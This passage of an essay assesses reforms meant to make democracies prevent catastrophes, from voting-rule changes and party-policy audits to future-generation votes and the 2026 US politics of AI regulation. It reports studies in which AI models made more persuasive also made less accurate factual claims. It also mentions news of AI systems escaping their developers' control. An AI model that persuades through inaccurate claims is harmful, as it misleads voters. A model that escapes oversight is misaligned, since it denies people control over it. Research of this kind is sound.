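Voters elsewhere have been reluctant to copy Alaska. In 2024, Colorado, Idaho and Nevada rejected ranked-choice proposals, Idaho by 69% to 31%, according to Reason's *Ranked Choice Voting Initiatives Massively Fail* (2024). Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) cites exit polls in which voters called the reform complicated and objected to its wealthy out-of-state backers. Alaskans kept their own system by only 743 votes that year, though they rejected a second repeal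 attempt in November 2026. Massachusetts voters turned down open primaries the same day, according to Lopez's *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*.

Many Republicans suspect that ranked-choice voting favours Democrats, and ten states with Republican-led legislatures banned it after March 2022. Australia's record offers little support for this suspicion. Right and centre-right parties have governed there for more than twice as long as the centre-left Labor Party since the country adopted the system, according to the Pulitzer Center.

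### Australia as a test of the package

Australia has used ranked-choice voting in national elections since 1918 and compulsory voting since the 1920s. It also holds elections on Saturdays and has independently drawn electoral boundaries. If Leigh's package led politicians to take catastrophe seriously, Australia should show some sign of it.

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, finds Leigh's account of populism persuasive in *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (Australian Book Review, 2022). He accepts that Australia's electoral rules may have spared the country the worst excesses of populism, but he thinks the previous decade offered no good evidence that they had produced far-sighted or competent government. Leigh won his own seat under these rules, and his early lack of interest in existential risk fits Evans's judgement.

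Even the claim that the rules make politics more moderate is uncertain. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer article, they push Australian parties towards the centre, but Atkinson and Ganz cite research that found little evidence of greater moderation than in other democracies.

Australia's record is inconclusive because it is only one country and nobody knows how it would have behaved under different rules. It also has no nuclear weapons, so its politicians have had less occasion to show good or bad judgement about them. Still, the result Evans describes makes sense, because the package encourages parties to offer what the median voter wants. If that voter never thinks about engineered pathogens, parties gain no reason to act on them. Less populism might make it easier to prevent a catastrophe once people wanted to, but that motivation has to come from something else.

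The political scientist Paul ’t Hart (2021) also finds the reforms disappointing. In *Welcome to the Titanic*, he calls them sensible maintenance for existing democracies, but far too small for the catastrophes in the first half of Leigh's book. He adds that Leigh mostly tries to repair American politics, although the dangers are global. For contrast, he describes the policy scholar Yehezkel Dror's proposal for a worldwide directorate of trained technocrats with the military power to enforce its decisions. ’t Hart considers that plan deeply controversial, but in proportion to the threat.

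### Auditing what parties promise

Voting rules affect what parties must do to win, but parties still choose what to promise. Independent auditors can assess those promises. Before most Dutch elections, the CPB, an independent government institute for economic analysis, calculates what parties' plans would cost and how they would affect the economy.

In 2023 parties had to send the CPB a list of specific measures by 21 August, according to its *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023). Officials discussed the list with each party and gave the party its budget results on 26 September. The party then had three days to submit a final version, and could make small changes until late October. The CPB published everything on 8 November, two weeks before the vote. Because parties could change a plan after learning what it would cost, the audit can improve their promises as well as inform voters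 about them.

CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* explains that the institute questions parties about their intentions so that these become concrete and comparable. This can expose results a party would prefer not to advertise. DutchNews.nl reported that the conservative-liberal VVD was the only party in the 2025 audit whose plans would increase poverty.

The 2025 audit also focused more on the long term. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) covers effects after the next government's term, including public debt in 2060, and adds measures of climate policy and nitrogen pollution. After the election, the parties forming a government asked for a similar analysis of their agreement. CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) found that the agreement would raise public debt relative to the size of the economy over the longer term.

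The audit has limits, some of which the CPB itself points out. It largely ignores whether a government could carry out the plans in time, and its results are not forecasts. In *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, an evaluation of an earlier edition, Overvest, Meijerink and Messelin report that some interviewees found the long-term indicators of limited use. A critic in Wynia's Week objects, in *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21*, that the CPB assumes the same underlying growth trend for every party, however different their policies.

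Taking part is also voluntary, and only ten of the 27 parties that stood in 2025 submitted their plans. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, a populist party that had won the most seats in 2023, did not. An audit can put little pressure on a party whose supporters don't mind that it refused.

Pandemic and AI policies would need a different kind of audit. In 2023 the institute counted only measures worth more than €200 million (CPB, 2023), so it would have excluded a €50 million laboratory network or an office to test AI systems. It would have counted the cost of a larger programme but not the benefit of the catastrophe it might prevent, so parties would look more responsible if they left the programme out.

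Auditors could avoid both problems by asking every party the same practical questions. For pandemics, they might ask how many weeks of protective equipment the country would hold, how quickly its laboratories could identify a new pathogen, and which budget would pay for this after the next election. For AI, they could ask which body would test the most capable systems, whether it could stop a release, and how many qualified staff it would employ. Parties could answer these questions without guessing the probability of extinction, and voters could see which parties had no plan.

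### Agreements to keep a policy in place

A party can win votes by promising to cancel a rival's prevention programme and return the money. If the main parties publicly agree to keep the programme, none of them can make that offer without breaking its word.

Sweden's pension reform is an example of an agreement that lasted. In 1994 five parties of the left and right agreed to replace a pension system that the country could not afford in the long run. A new government took office that year but continued the work, and parliament passed the main laws in 1998. The system fixes the contribution rate and automatically slows the growth of pensions if its obligations exceed its assets. The parties meet in a working group to agree on changes. When the automatic rule reduced pensions after the 2008 financial crisis, politicians softened the effect but kept the system.

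Sweden's energy agreement of 2016 did not last. Five parties, again from both sides, set a target of 100% renewable electricity by 2040, but added that this was not a deadline for closing nuclear power stations. Each side could therefore interpret the agreement as it wished. The Moderates and the Christian Democrats left in 2019 because they wanted a larger role for nuclear power. They entered government in 2022, and the following year parliament changed the target to "fossil-free" electricity, which includes nuclear power.

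Two cases can't prove why some agreements last, but the difference between these two suggests a possible reason. The pension agreement put its most painful decisions into law and gave the parties a regular way to settle disputes. The energy agreement left the main disagreement unresolved, and a party could leave with few consequences once its voters or leaders wanted something else.

An agreement on pandemics could follow the pension model. The parties would pass a law that set a minimum budget, raised it each year with inflation, and required the government to replace stockpiled equipment before it expired. A joint working group would review the results. A later majority could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly instead of letting the stockpile run down.

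AI policy is harder to settle in advance because the technology changes quickly. A rule based on the size of today's systems might soon cover too many systems or miss the dangerous ones. Parties could instead agree on an institution and its powers, such as an inspectorate that may test the most capable systems and block their release. Its experts could revise the tests. The parties would have to agree explicitly on the power to block a release, because an agreement only that AI should be "safe" would probably fail the first time a company and the inspectors disagreed.

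Agreements like these could also help populists, who could use them to argue that the established parties collude against the people. The parties might also agree on a bad policy, which would then be harder to remove. They could reduce both dangers by publishing the evidence for the policy and setting a date, midway between elections, to review the policy in public.

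## Changing who votes, how votes count and how voters decide

Electoral rules that push parties towards the median voter help to prevent catastrophe only if that voter cares about preventing it. Some reformers would therefore change the electorate by giving younger people more influence or appointing guardians to vote for future people. Others would give existing voters an extra vote to cast for the future, or try to improve how people judge their choices.

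### Giving younger people more influence

The argument for younger voters starts from self-interest. If a technology has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a 20-year-old who would otherwise live another 65 years has about a 6.3% chance of dying that way. A 70-year-old with 15 years left has about a 1.5% chance. The difference is smaller if the danger is near. Over the next ten years both face the same risk of about 1%, though the younger one would lose more years of life.

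The simplest reform is to lower the voting age. In 2007, Austria lowered it to 16 for national elections. This probably has little effect on results, because it adds few voters and young adults often don't vote. In Japan's 2009 general election, turnout was about 47% among people aged 20 to 24 and 85% among those aged 65 to 69, according to Aoki and Vaithianathan (2012), in *Intergenerational Voter Preference Survey*. They describe a proposal to correct for this with "age districts", which would group voters by age instead of address and give each age group its own representatives, however few of its members voted. Only 16% of the parents of minors they surveyed supported the idea.

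Age-weighted voting, which MacAskill has advocated, would count a young person's vote more than an old person's. Suppose 40 of 100 voters are under 45, and 22 of them support a prevention programme, along with 27 of the 60 older voters. With equal votes it fails, 49 to 51. If each younger vote counts double, it passes with 71 votes out of 140. But if older voters are more supportive, with 33 of them and 18 younger voters in favour, the programme passes with equal votes, 51 to 49, and fails under age weighting, with 69 out of 140.

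Evidence on which case is more realistic is mixed. In the comments on *Institutions for Future Generations*, one reader cites a nationally representative survey that found no sign that younger people were more likely to consider future people equally deserving of help, although older people did give more priority to people alive today. Another comment cites a short review of psychological research suggesting that older people discount the future less. A third reader tries to reconcile such findings by arguing that older people have little reason to save for their own distant future, but that their self-interest may therefore compete less with their concern for others.

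The United Nations University reports that older people often do better than the young in workshops where participants imagine themselves living in the future. When asked about life in 2050, young participants typically mentioned flying cars and gadgets, while older ones described social structures, the environment and human well-being. This evidence does not concern nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, so it gives little reason to expect that weighting votes by age would help prevent catastrophes involving either.

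### Guardians for people not yet born

Even a voting age of zero would leave out people who do not yet exist. Under guardianship voting, a formal body of living people would cast ballots on their behalf.

The first difficulty is deciding how many votes to give the guardians. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, so giving guardians one vote per future person would leave living voters with no influence. Any smaller number would be arbitrary. If guardians held 10 votes alongside 100 ordinary voters, a measure they favoured would need 46 ordinary supporters instead of 51. They would decide close contests but could not pass a measure that only 30 ordinary voters supported.

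Close contests are also the ones parties most want to win, so every party would have a strong reason to influence the choice of guardians. Short-term interests could put pressure on the guardians, as they could on any other public body for future people, and would have more reason to do so because the guardians' votes would count directly.

### An extra vote for the future

Demeny voting leaves the decision with ordinary voters. It is named after the demographer Paul Demeny, who suggested in 1986 that parents vote on behalf of their children, partly to make governments do more for families. In another version, some or all voters get a second vote to cast on behalf of future people.

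Governments have almost never tried even extra votes for parents. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, mention that fathers of four or more children had a second vote in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco between the world wars. The idea also came up in the German parliament and in a draft of Hungary's new constitution, but neither country adopted it.

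Suppose 100 voters each have one ordinary vote and one future vote, and a prevention programme needs more than half of the 200 votes to pass. If 40 voters favour the programme and cast both votes for it, it has 80 votes. It then passes only if more than 20 of the other 60 voters oppose it with their ordinary vote but support it with their future vote. With only 25 firm supporters, it would need more than 50 of the other 75 voters to split their votes in this way.

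A voter who thinks the programme would not work has no reason to split, because they will expect it to fail future people as well. Splitting makes sense for someone who accepts that the programme would protect future people but does not want to pay for it. The reform can therefore help with opposition that comes from selfishness or impatience, but not with opposition from voters who doubt that the programme would work.

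### What Japanese parents would do with a child's vote

Aoki and Vaithianathan tested whether parents would use a second vote differently from their first. In December 2011 they surveyed 2,056 Japanese voters online, including 1,027 who had at least one child under 20, the voting age at the time. Respondents chose the most important policy from a list of 11. Parents of minors then chose again on behalf of their youngest child.

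Of these parents, 8% put education first for themselves, but 30% put it first for their child. The share putting pensions first fell from 15% to 4%. Some parents would also have given the child's vote to a different party from their own, including a quarter of those who would have voted for the governing Democratic Party themselves.

It is less clear that the children would have benefited. The second votes did not go mainly to parties associated with education, and families supported much the same parties as everyone else. When parents had two votes, the share who backed no party fell from 61% to about 40%. Aoki and Vaithianathan suspect that some parents split their votes between two parties that each partly suited them. They think parties in an ageing country all cater to older voters but would rewrite their manifestos if children's votes became worth winning.

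John and MacAskill cite the survey as some evidence that people with an explicit duty to represent future generations would focus more on the long term. But the parents were thinking of children they already knew and loved, and the respondents were younger than the Japanese electorate. The survey also gives little reason to expect more effort to prevent catastrophes. The closest item on the list was security, which 13% of parents put first for themselves and 15% for their child, while 0.3% put science and technology first in each case.

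*Support for Franchise Extension for Children* (Vaithianathan, Aoki and Sbai, 2013) used the same survey to compare parents whose youngest child was just under 20 with parents whose youngest had just turned 20. The two groups are alike in most ways, but only the first would gain a vote. Opposition to the scheme was about 29% in the first group and 59% in the second, which suggests that many people object to losing influence relative to others.

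Giving every voter one future vote would avoid that problem because nobody's share of the votes would shrink. It would not satisfy people who reject proxy voting altogether. That was the most common objection, given by more than half the opponents in every group. Others doubted that parents would vote in the child's interest.

### Laboratory tests of the extra vote

Laboratory experiments more closely resemble voting for future people, since participants vote on behalf of strangers. *Hearing the voice of future generations* (Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo, 2015) reported the first experiment on Demeny voting. In each group of three participants, two represented the present generation and the third represented a future generation that could not vote.

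A later version, *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), involved 321 participants at two Japanese universities. The two voters chose between 500 yen for everyone and a split that gave them 600 yen each and the third person 300. Under one rule, each voter had a single vote. Under another, one voter had a second vote to cast for the future generation but could use it however they liked.

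About 70% of the second votes went to the equal split, compared with 31% of the same people's first votes. Many participants therefore separated their own interests from those of the person they represented. If 100 voters with two votes each behaved this way, the equal split would get about 101 of the 200 votes, so a slightly less generous electorate would reject it.

The researchers also worried that voters without a second vote might become more selfish. When they did not explain why the other person had two votes, the share of single-vote participants who chose the equal split fell from 35% to 30%, a drop that could be due to chance. When they explained that the extra vote was for the future generation, the share went from 37% to 38%.

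Katsuki and Hizen used a longer game in which damage builds up over six generations, each a group of three students. The first group chooses between taking 3,600 yen and taking 2,700 yen. Each time a group takes the larger sum, both options fall by 900 yen for the next group. The 144 participants voted without discussion and did not know who else was in their group. The researchers then used a computer to combine the votes into 50 million random sequences of six groups.

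When each member had one vote, groups made the sustainable choice 9% of the time, and none of the 50 million sequences had six sustainable choices in a row. Giving one member a second vote to cast on behalf of later groups raised the rate of sustainable choices to 15%, and giving everyone a second vote raised it to 17%.

The extra votes had little effect because only about half of them went to the sustainable option. When future votes split evenly, a policy that most people oppose with their own vote still loses. In the earlier example, the prevention programme would get 40 ordinary votes and 50 future votes, which is only 90 out of 200. Katsuki and Hizen note that their instructions referred to "subsequent groups" instead of future generations, so a real ballot that made its purpose clearer might work better.

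They contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, in which ordinary voting worked very well. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If the total taken exceeded a limit, such as 50 units, the next generation got nothing and the game ended. When people decided individually how much to take, most showed restraint, but a greedy minority pushed the total over the limit. When they voted and everyone received the median proposal, groups nearly always stayed within the limit. Voting can do little, however, when most voters are greedy.

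Hauser's game resembles a humanity-ending technology more closely, because one bad decision cannot be undone. Its results suggest that extra votes may be unnecessary if most people want to prevent the catastrophe and can see how to do it. But participants knew exactly where the limit was, whereas nobody knows how many laboratories can work on a dangerous pathogen before one causes a disaster.

Extra votes may also make some parents vote more selfishly. Katsuki and Hizen describe an online experiment in which parents voted on how much of their own money to donate to organisations that help future generations. With one vote each, mothers of children under the voting age chose larger donations than other participants did. The difference disappeared when they had an extra vote for their children. Perhaps some felt that the second vote fulfilled their duty to the future, leaving them free to use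 the first for themselves.

### Speaking for an imagined future generation

Future Design is a Japanese research programme that tries to change how people think before they decide. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who helped found it, argues that people can put future generations first but that markets and democracy do not bring out this ability. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) presents the method as a way to activate it.

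*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016), the best-known experiment, used the game that Katsuki and Hizen later adapted. Groups of three talked face to face for ten minutes, chose an option and agreed on how to divide the money. In some groups, one member played an "imaginary future generation", instructed to negotiate on behalf of later groups. These groups made the sustainable choice 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without such a member.

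This effect is much larger than that of extra votes. Talking may account for some of the difference, since even the groups without a spokesperson for the future did about three times as well as groups that voted in silence. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, but people plausibly find it harder to defend a selfish choice face to face than to make one by secret ballot.

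A rate of 60% may still be too low when every generation has to choose well. If each of five successive groups has a 60% chance of making the sustainable choice, the chance that all five do so is about 8%. If each has a 28% chance, it is about 0.2%. In the game, a bad choice costs the next group 900 yen and later groups can stop the decline, but one bad choice about a humanity-ending technology could leave no later generation to correct it.

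Participants who speak from the year 2060 also assume that humanity survived until then. They can easily complain about debts, old pipes or a warmer climate, but they may be less likely to mention an engineered plague, because in their story it never happened. Organisers could correct for this by asking someone to speak for people who would never be born if the catastrophe occurred, though the published experiments do not test that role.

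Other research supports the idea that drawing attention to future generations helps. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 2,200 participants in total, who shared a limited resource. Participants were more likely to use it sustainably when they knew their decisions would affect a future generation. Moderate payments for sustainable use did not work on their own, but combining them with this knowledge worked best. Researchers who ran Future Design pilots on housing and water management in the Netherlands found that the method needed adapting to each setting. *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs* (Ghinna and Kotani, 2025) reviewed 119 publications from 20 years and concluded that policies and interventions of this kind remain underdeveloped.

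Future Design would be easiest to use in small groups that already meet, such as a cabinet committee, a party's manifesto team or a citizens' assembly. Reaching a whole electorate would be expensive. *Institutions for Future Generations* lists an "Intergenerational Deliberation Day", when schools, governments and other bodies would discuss issues that affect future people. If 50 million voters each spent four hours on it, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the day would cost $4 billion, twice the annual cost of the hypothetical prevention programme described earlier.

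### Voter tests and epistocracy

Another way to change how an electorate decides is to give more weight to people who know more, a system called epistocracy. The philosopher Jason Brennan discusses several forms in *Against Democracy* (2016). A government could require voters to pass an exam on politics, or let everyone vote but give extra votes to those who pass, as in John Stuart Mill's plural voting. It could also choose a small number of voters by lottery and have them study the issues before they vote.

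Selecting a small electorate would give each voter a reason to learn, as Guerrero's small legislatures would. An exam in a national election would not give voters this reason, because the self-interested voter in the earlier example would still gain only a tenth of a cent, on average, from voting correctly.

Brennan also considers a method that excludes no one. Everyone votes, answers a short quiz on political facts and gives details such as age, income and region. Statisticians then estimate how the whole population would vote if everyone had scored well. For example, suppose half the voters live in cities and half in rural areas, and most high scorers are from cities. If 80% of urban high scorers and 60% of rural ones support a programme, the estimate for the whole electorate is 70%, even if only 45% of people voted for it. Cities get no extra weight for having more high scorers.

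The estimate assumes that knowledge explains why high scorers vote differently. But they may also be more interested in politics, more trusting of officials or more loyal to a party, and the quiz cannot separate all of these traits from knowledge. Whoever wrote the questions and chose the statistical model would greatly influence the result.

Knowing more about politics may not improve people's judgement about rare disasters, which is the more basic problem for preventing catastrophe. Politicians know far more about politics than most people, yet Sheffer and colleagues found them at least as prone as citizens to common errors of judgement. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, published in 2005, found that political experts often predicted events little better than simple statistical rules did.

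An examiner who wanted to give more votes to the best judges of extinction risk would not know whom to favour, because specialists and skilled forecasters disagree about the size of the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 6% among specialists in the relevant dangers and 1% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer.

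Voters still need some knowledge. They cannot reward a government for a vaccine stockpile they have never heard of, or hold anyone to account if they do not know which minister is responsible. But a government can publish that information without changing anyone's right to vote.

### Changing people's moral dispositions

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think voters' moral psychology is a more basic problem than their lack of knowledge. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups whose members could affect only those nearby. People therefore care most about their relatives and friends, respond weakly to large numbers of victims, and feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent.

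Modern technology makes these limits dangerous. Harming people is generally easier than helping them, and science steadily increases the number of people an individual or small group can kill. Democracies will struggle to respond because voters share these limits. Moral education has improved people's behaviour, but Persson and Savulescu think it works too slowly. They want research into moral enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice.

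More altruism could, in principle, overcome rational ignorance. In the earlier example, studying the prevention programme was worthwhile for a voter who valued every fellow citizen as much as herself, and it would still be worthwhile if she gave each stranger at least 40% of the weight she gave herself. An enhancement that raised that weight from 1% to 10% would not be enough.

But no known treatment reliably makes people even modestly more concerned for strangers. Persson and Savulescu discuss oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to increase trust in some experiments. Later attempts to reproduce that result often failed, and other studies found that oxytocin can make people favour their own group, which could make an international conflict worse. A general increase in empathy might also draw attention to one suffering child on the news and away from the many people a pandemic could kill.

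The treatment would also have to reach almost everyone to stop individuals from causing a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could. A population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people, and treating 99% of the population at random would leave 80 of them untreated. The most dangerous people would probably be the least willing to take part. For this reason, Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that a safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. But a government able to impose an enhancement on the whole world could probably restrict the dangerous technologies instead.

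Timing is just as serious a problem. Researchers would first have to find a treatment, test it for long-term effects and persuade the public to accept it. If it worked only on young children, people who had received it would not make up half of a typical electorate until about 50 years after the programme began. Leaders tend to be older than voters, so the treatment would take even longer to reach most of them. Persson and Savulescu accept that the research is at an early stage, so their argument supports starting it more than relying on it against present dangers.

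### AI systems that persuade voters

Biological enhancement remains speculative, but AI systems can already change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models talk to almost 77,000 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

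*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports other experiments, run during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a conversation with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A shift on this scale does not always change a vote, but many elections are close enough for a small fraction of these effects to matter.

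In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues then found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. The donations show that the systems can change what people do with their money as well as the opinions they report.

Participants in such experiments agree to have the conversation and give it their attention. A campaign has to reach people who are busy or uninterested in politics, and its opponents can use the same tools. AI systems could also help voters learn. If a chatbot reduced the time needed to understand a prevention programme from ten hours to half an hour, the cost to the voter in the earlier example would fall from $200 to $10. A self-interested voter would still not bother, but many additional public-spirited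 voters might.

Future votes could be especially easy to influence, because a voter knows what she wants for herself but has to guess what future people would want. Suppose the prevention programme gets 40 ordinary votes and 65 future votes, and passes with 105 of 200. A campaign could defeat it by persuading six of those 65 voters that future generations would prefer lower public debt.

A voter exam would offer little protection. People who pass it may know how their government works and still have no way to check a confident claim about virology. If the most persuasive AI systems are also the least accurate, a voter could finish a long conversation with one feeling better informed but holding more false beliefs. The risk is greatest when the issue is AI itself, since companies that oppose a new safety law may also control the most persuasive systems.

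Citizens' assemblies and Future Design groups are easier to protect than a whole electorate because their organisers can decide who addresses the members, give both sides equal time and have experts check claims on the spot. But organisers can't control who contacts members at home in the evening, and an interest group that wants to sway a 250-person assembly can easily afford to have an AI talk to each member separately.

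## Winning safeguards through existing elections

Extra votes, lotteries and new legislative houses would take years to introduce, and politicians who won under the present rules would have to approve them. A rival view is that campaigners should leave the rules alone and make the danger matter to voters, because politicians will then act on it to keep their jobs. AI is the best current test of this view, because companies and campaigners spent heavily in the 2026 US elections to influence how strictly the government would regulate it.

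### From public worry to an enforced rule

Elections produce a safeguard only if several things happen in order:

1. Many people worry about the danger and support a remedy.
2. Some of them care enough to choose a candidate because of it.
3. Candidates notice this and promise to act.
4. The winners pass a law, although opponents need to block it at only one stage.
5. Officials enforce the law against companies that would rather ignore it.

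Texas went through much of this process in 2026, though over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. As Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the centre of AI development. When opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was "in name only".

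Nobody had to change the electoral system to make Abbott reverse his position. But voters could easily tell whether he had kept his promise, because a data centre is a visible building that uses local water and electricity. They would find it much harder to check whether a company had properly tested an AI system for dangerous abilities.

### Why a popular law can fail

To win, a politician has to consider how many people would change their vote over a law, not only how many support it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters favour an AI safety law and 300 oppose it. If 3% of supporters and 10% of opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who backs the law gains 21 votes and loses 30.

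If campaigners persuaded 50 opponents to support the law, the candidate would still lose more votes (25) than they gained (about 23). But if instead the share of supporters who vote on the issue rose from 3% to 6%, the candidate would gain 42 votes and lose 30. Campaigners for a law that is already popular may therefore achieve more by getting more of its supporters to vote on the issue than by finding new supporters.

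Opponents often care more because a law's costs fall on a few companies while its benefits are spread over everyone. Most voters have little reason to study a bill (the rational ignorance described earlier), but a company that must obey it has good reason to read every clause. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Four in five Americans supported it, according to the magazine New Humanist, but lobbying by OpenAI and industry groups contributed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto.

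Opponents have even more opportunities to block a law in Congress. A federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a law that most of the public and most of Congress want.

### Yudkowsky's proposed law and the politics it would need

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a far stricter law than the one that failed in California. In April 2026, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that governments should stop AI development before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His argument runs as follows:

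1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and the first serious failure might leave nobody to correct the mistake.
2. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people everywhere, so a national ban would not protect even the country that adopted it.
3. Stopping one company or researcher would achieve little, because others would buy the same computer chips and continue the work.
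4. Only a rule that governments enforce everywhere could work.

Yudkowsky proposes a treaty under which countries would keep the specialised chips needed for large AI systems in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, other countries would have to be willing to destroy the illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He rejects violence by individuals, partly because it would not stop AI development and would turn the public against the people trying to prevent extinction.

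Yudkowsky's main precedent is the international effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite their hostility, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. This is evidence for the rival view, since governments did it without any of the reforms described in earlier sections. But the effort only slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky says North Korea now has about 50 bombs. On his account of superintelligence, a single country that escaped the rules could be enough to end humanity.

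The second and third steps depend heavily on the first. If developers can learn to control very capable systems through testing, a national law that makes them test more carefully could reduce the risk even if other countries do nothing.

Yudkowsky explains what the law should do in more detail than how politicians would come to pass it. Kuperman replied in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), arguing for electoral pressure to get it passed. Kuperman concludes from three cases that Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws when its members can safely ignore the issue at elections. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it, yet it continues. The Environmental Protection Agency did not ban chrysotile asbestos until 2024, although people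 had long known that asbestos causes cancer.

These examples support the claim that public approval is not enough, but Kuperman chose them because Congress was slow to act. Many states have legalised marijuana while Congress has not, so campaigners who fail nationally can still succeed elsewhere. That is less helpful for Yudkowsky's treaty, which would need national governments to agree to it.

Kuperman also wants people worried about AI to support Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for president. One critic used invented probabilities to argue that persuading a leading candidate could work better. If campaigners could create either a 10% chance that a leading candidate accepts a treaty or a 1% chance of electing an outsider who certainly would, the first plan would be ten times as likely to produce a treaty. Kuperman answered that campaigners can do both, and that leading candidates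 will not take the issue seriously until someone shows that voters do.

Others doubt that AI decides many votes. Some think this doesn't matter, because a president who believed that AI might kill their own family would act without waiting for voters. Kuperman replies that even leading AI researchers disagree about the danger, and that politicians know less than those researchers and hear more from lobbyists. Voters' priorities could also change suddenly, as they did in the weeks before the first COVID-19 lockdowns.

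### What Americans fear from AI

Most Americans say they are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,202 adults polled between 24 and 27 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 adults a more direct question in an online poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September. (The firm is not the American political group of the same name discussed below.) According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Both polls followed weeks of news about AI systems escaping their developers' control, so the figures might fall when the news changes.

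People worry more about what other people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI systems doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, also found more concern about human use. Either could end humanity; for example, someone might use AI to help design a pathogen.

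Support for caution is broad, but fewer people want a complete halt. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Very few people in the CBS News survey wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

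Concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the gap keeps growing, it will be harder to assemble 60 senators from both parties.

### What they vote on

AI ranks much lower when pollsters ask people which issues matter to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, found that 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote for Congress, compared with 84% for the economy. AI came eleventh out of 16 issues.

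The results after the election were similar. Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026) reported findings from the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 100,000 midterm voters. About six in ten said AI would hurt society more than help it, but only about a quarter called it a crucial factor in their vote.

An NBC exit poll seems to show a stronger effect. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. But the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same question as covering both AI and data centres. If so, voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction could have given the same answer.

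Most opposition to data centres has little to do with extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its industry. Job losses are a separate worry, although in the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

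These polls show that many Americans have the worry that the process starts with, and that some voters cared about AI when they voted. No poll included a question about whether the risk of extinction would decide people's votes, so the results don't show how many of those voters were thinking about human survival.

A politician could therefore satisfy most opponents of a data centre by moving it to another county or making its owner pay for new power lines. Neither measure would make the AI systems running there safer. A moratorium on construction might slow AI development, but companies could build in another state or country.

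### Money for and against regulation

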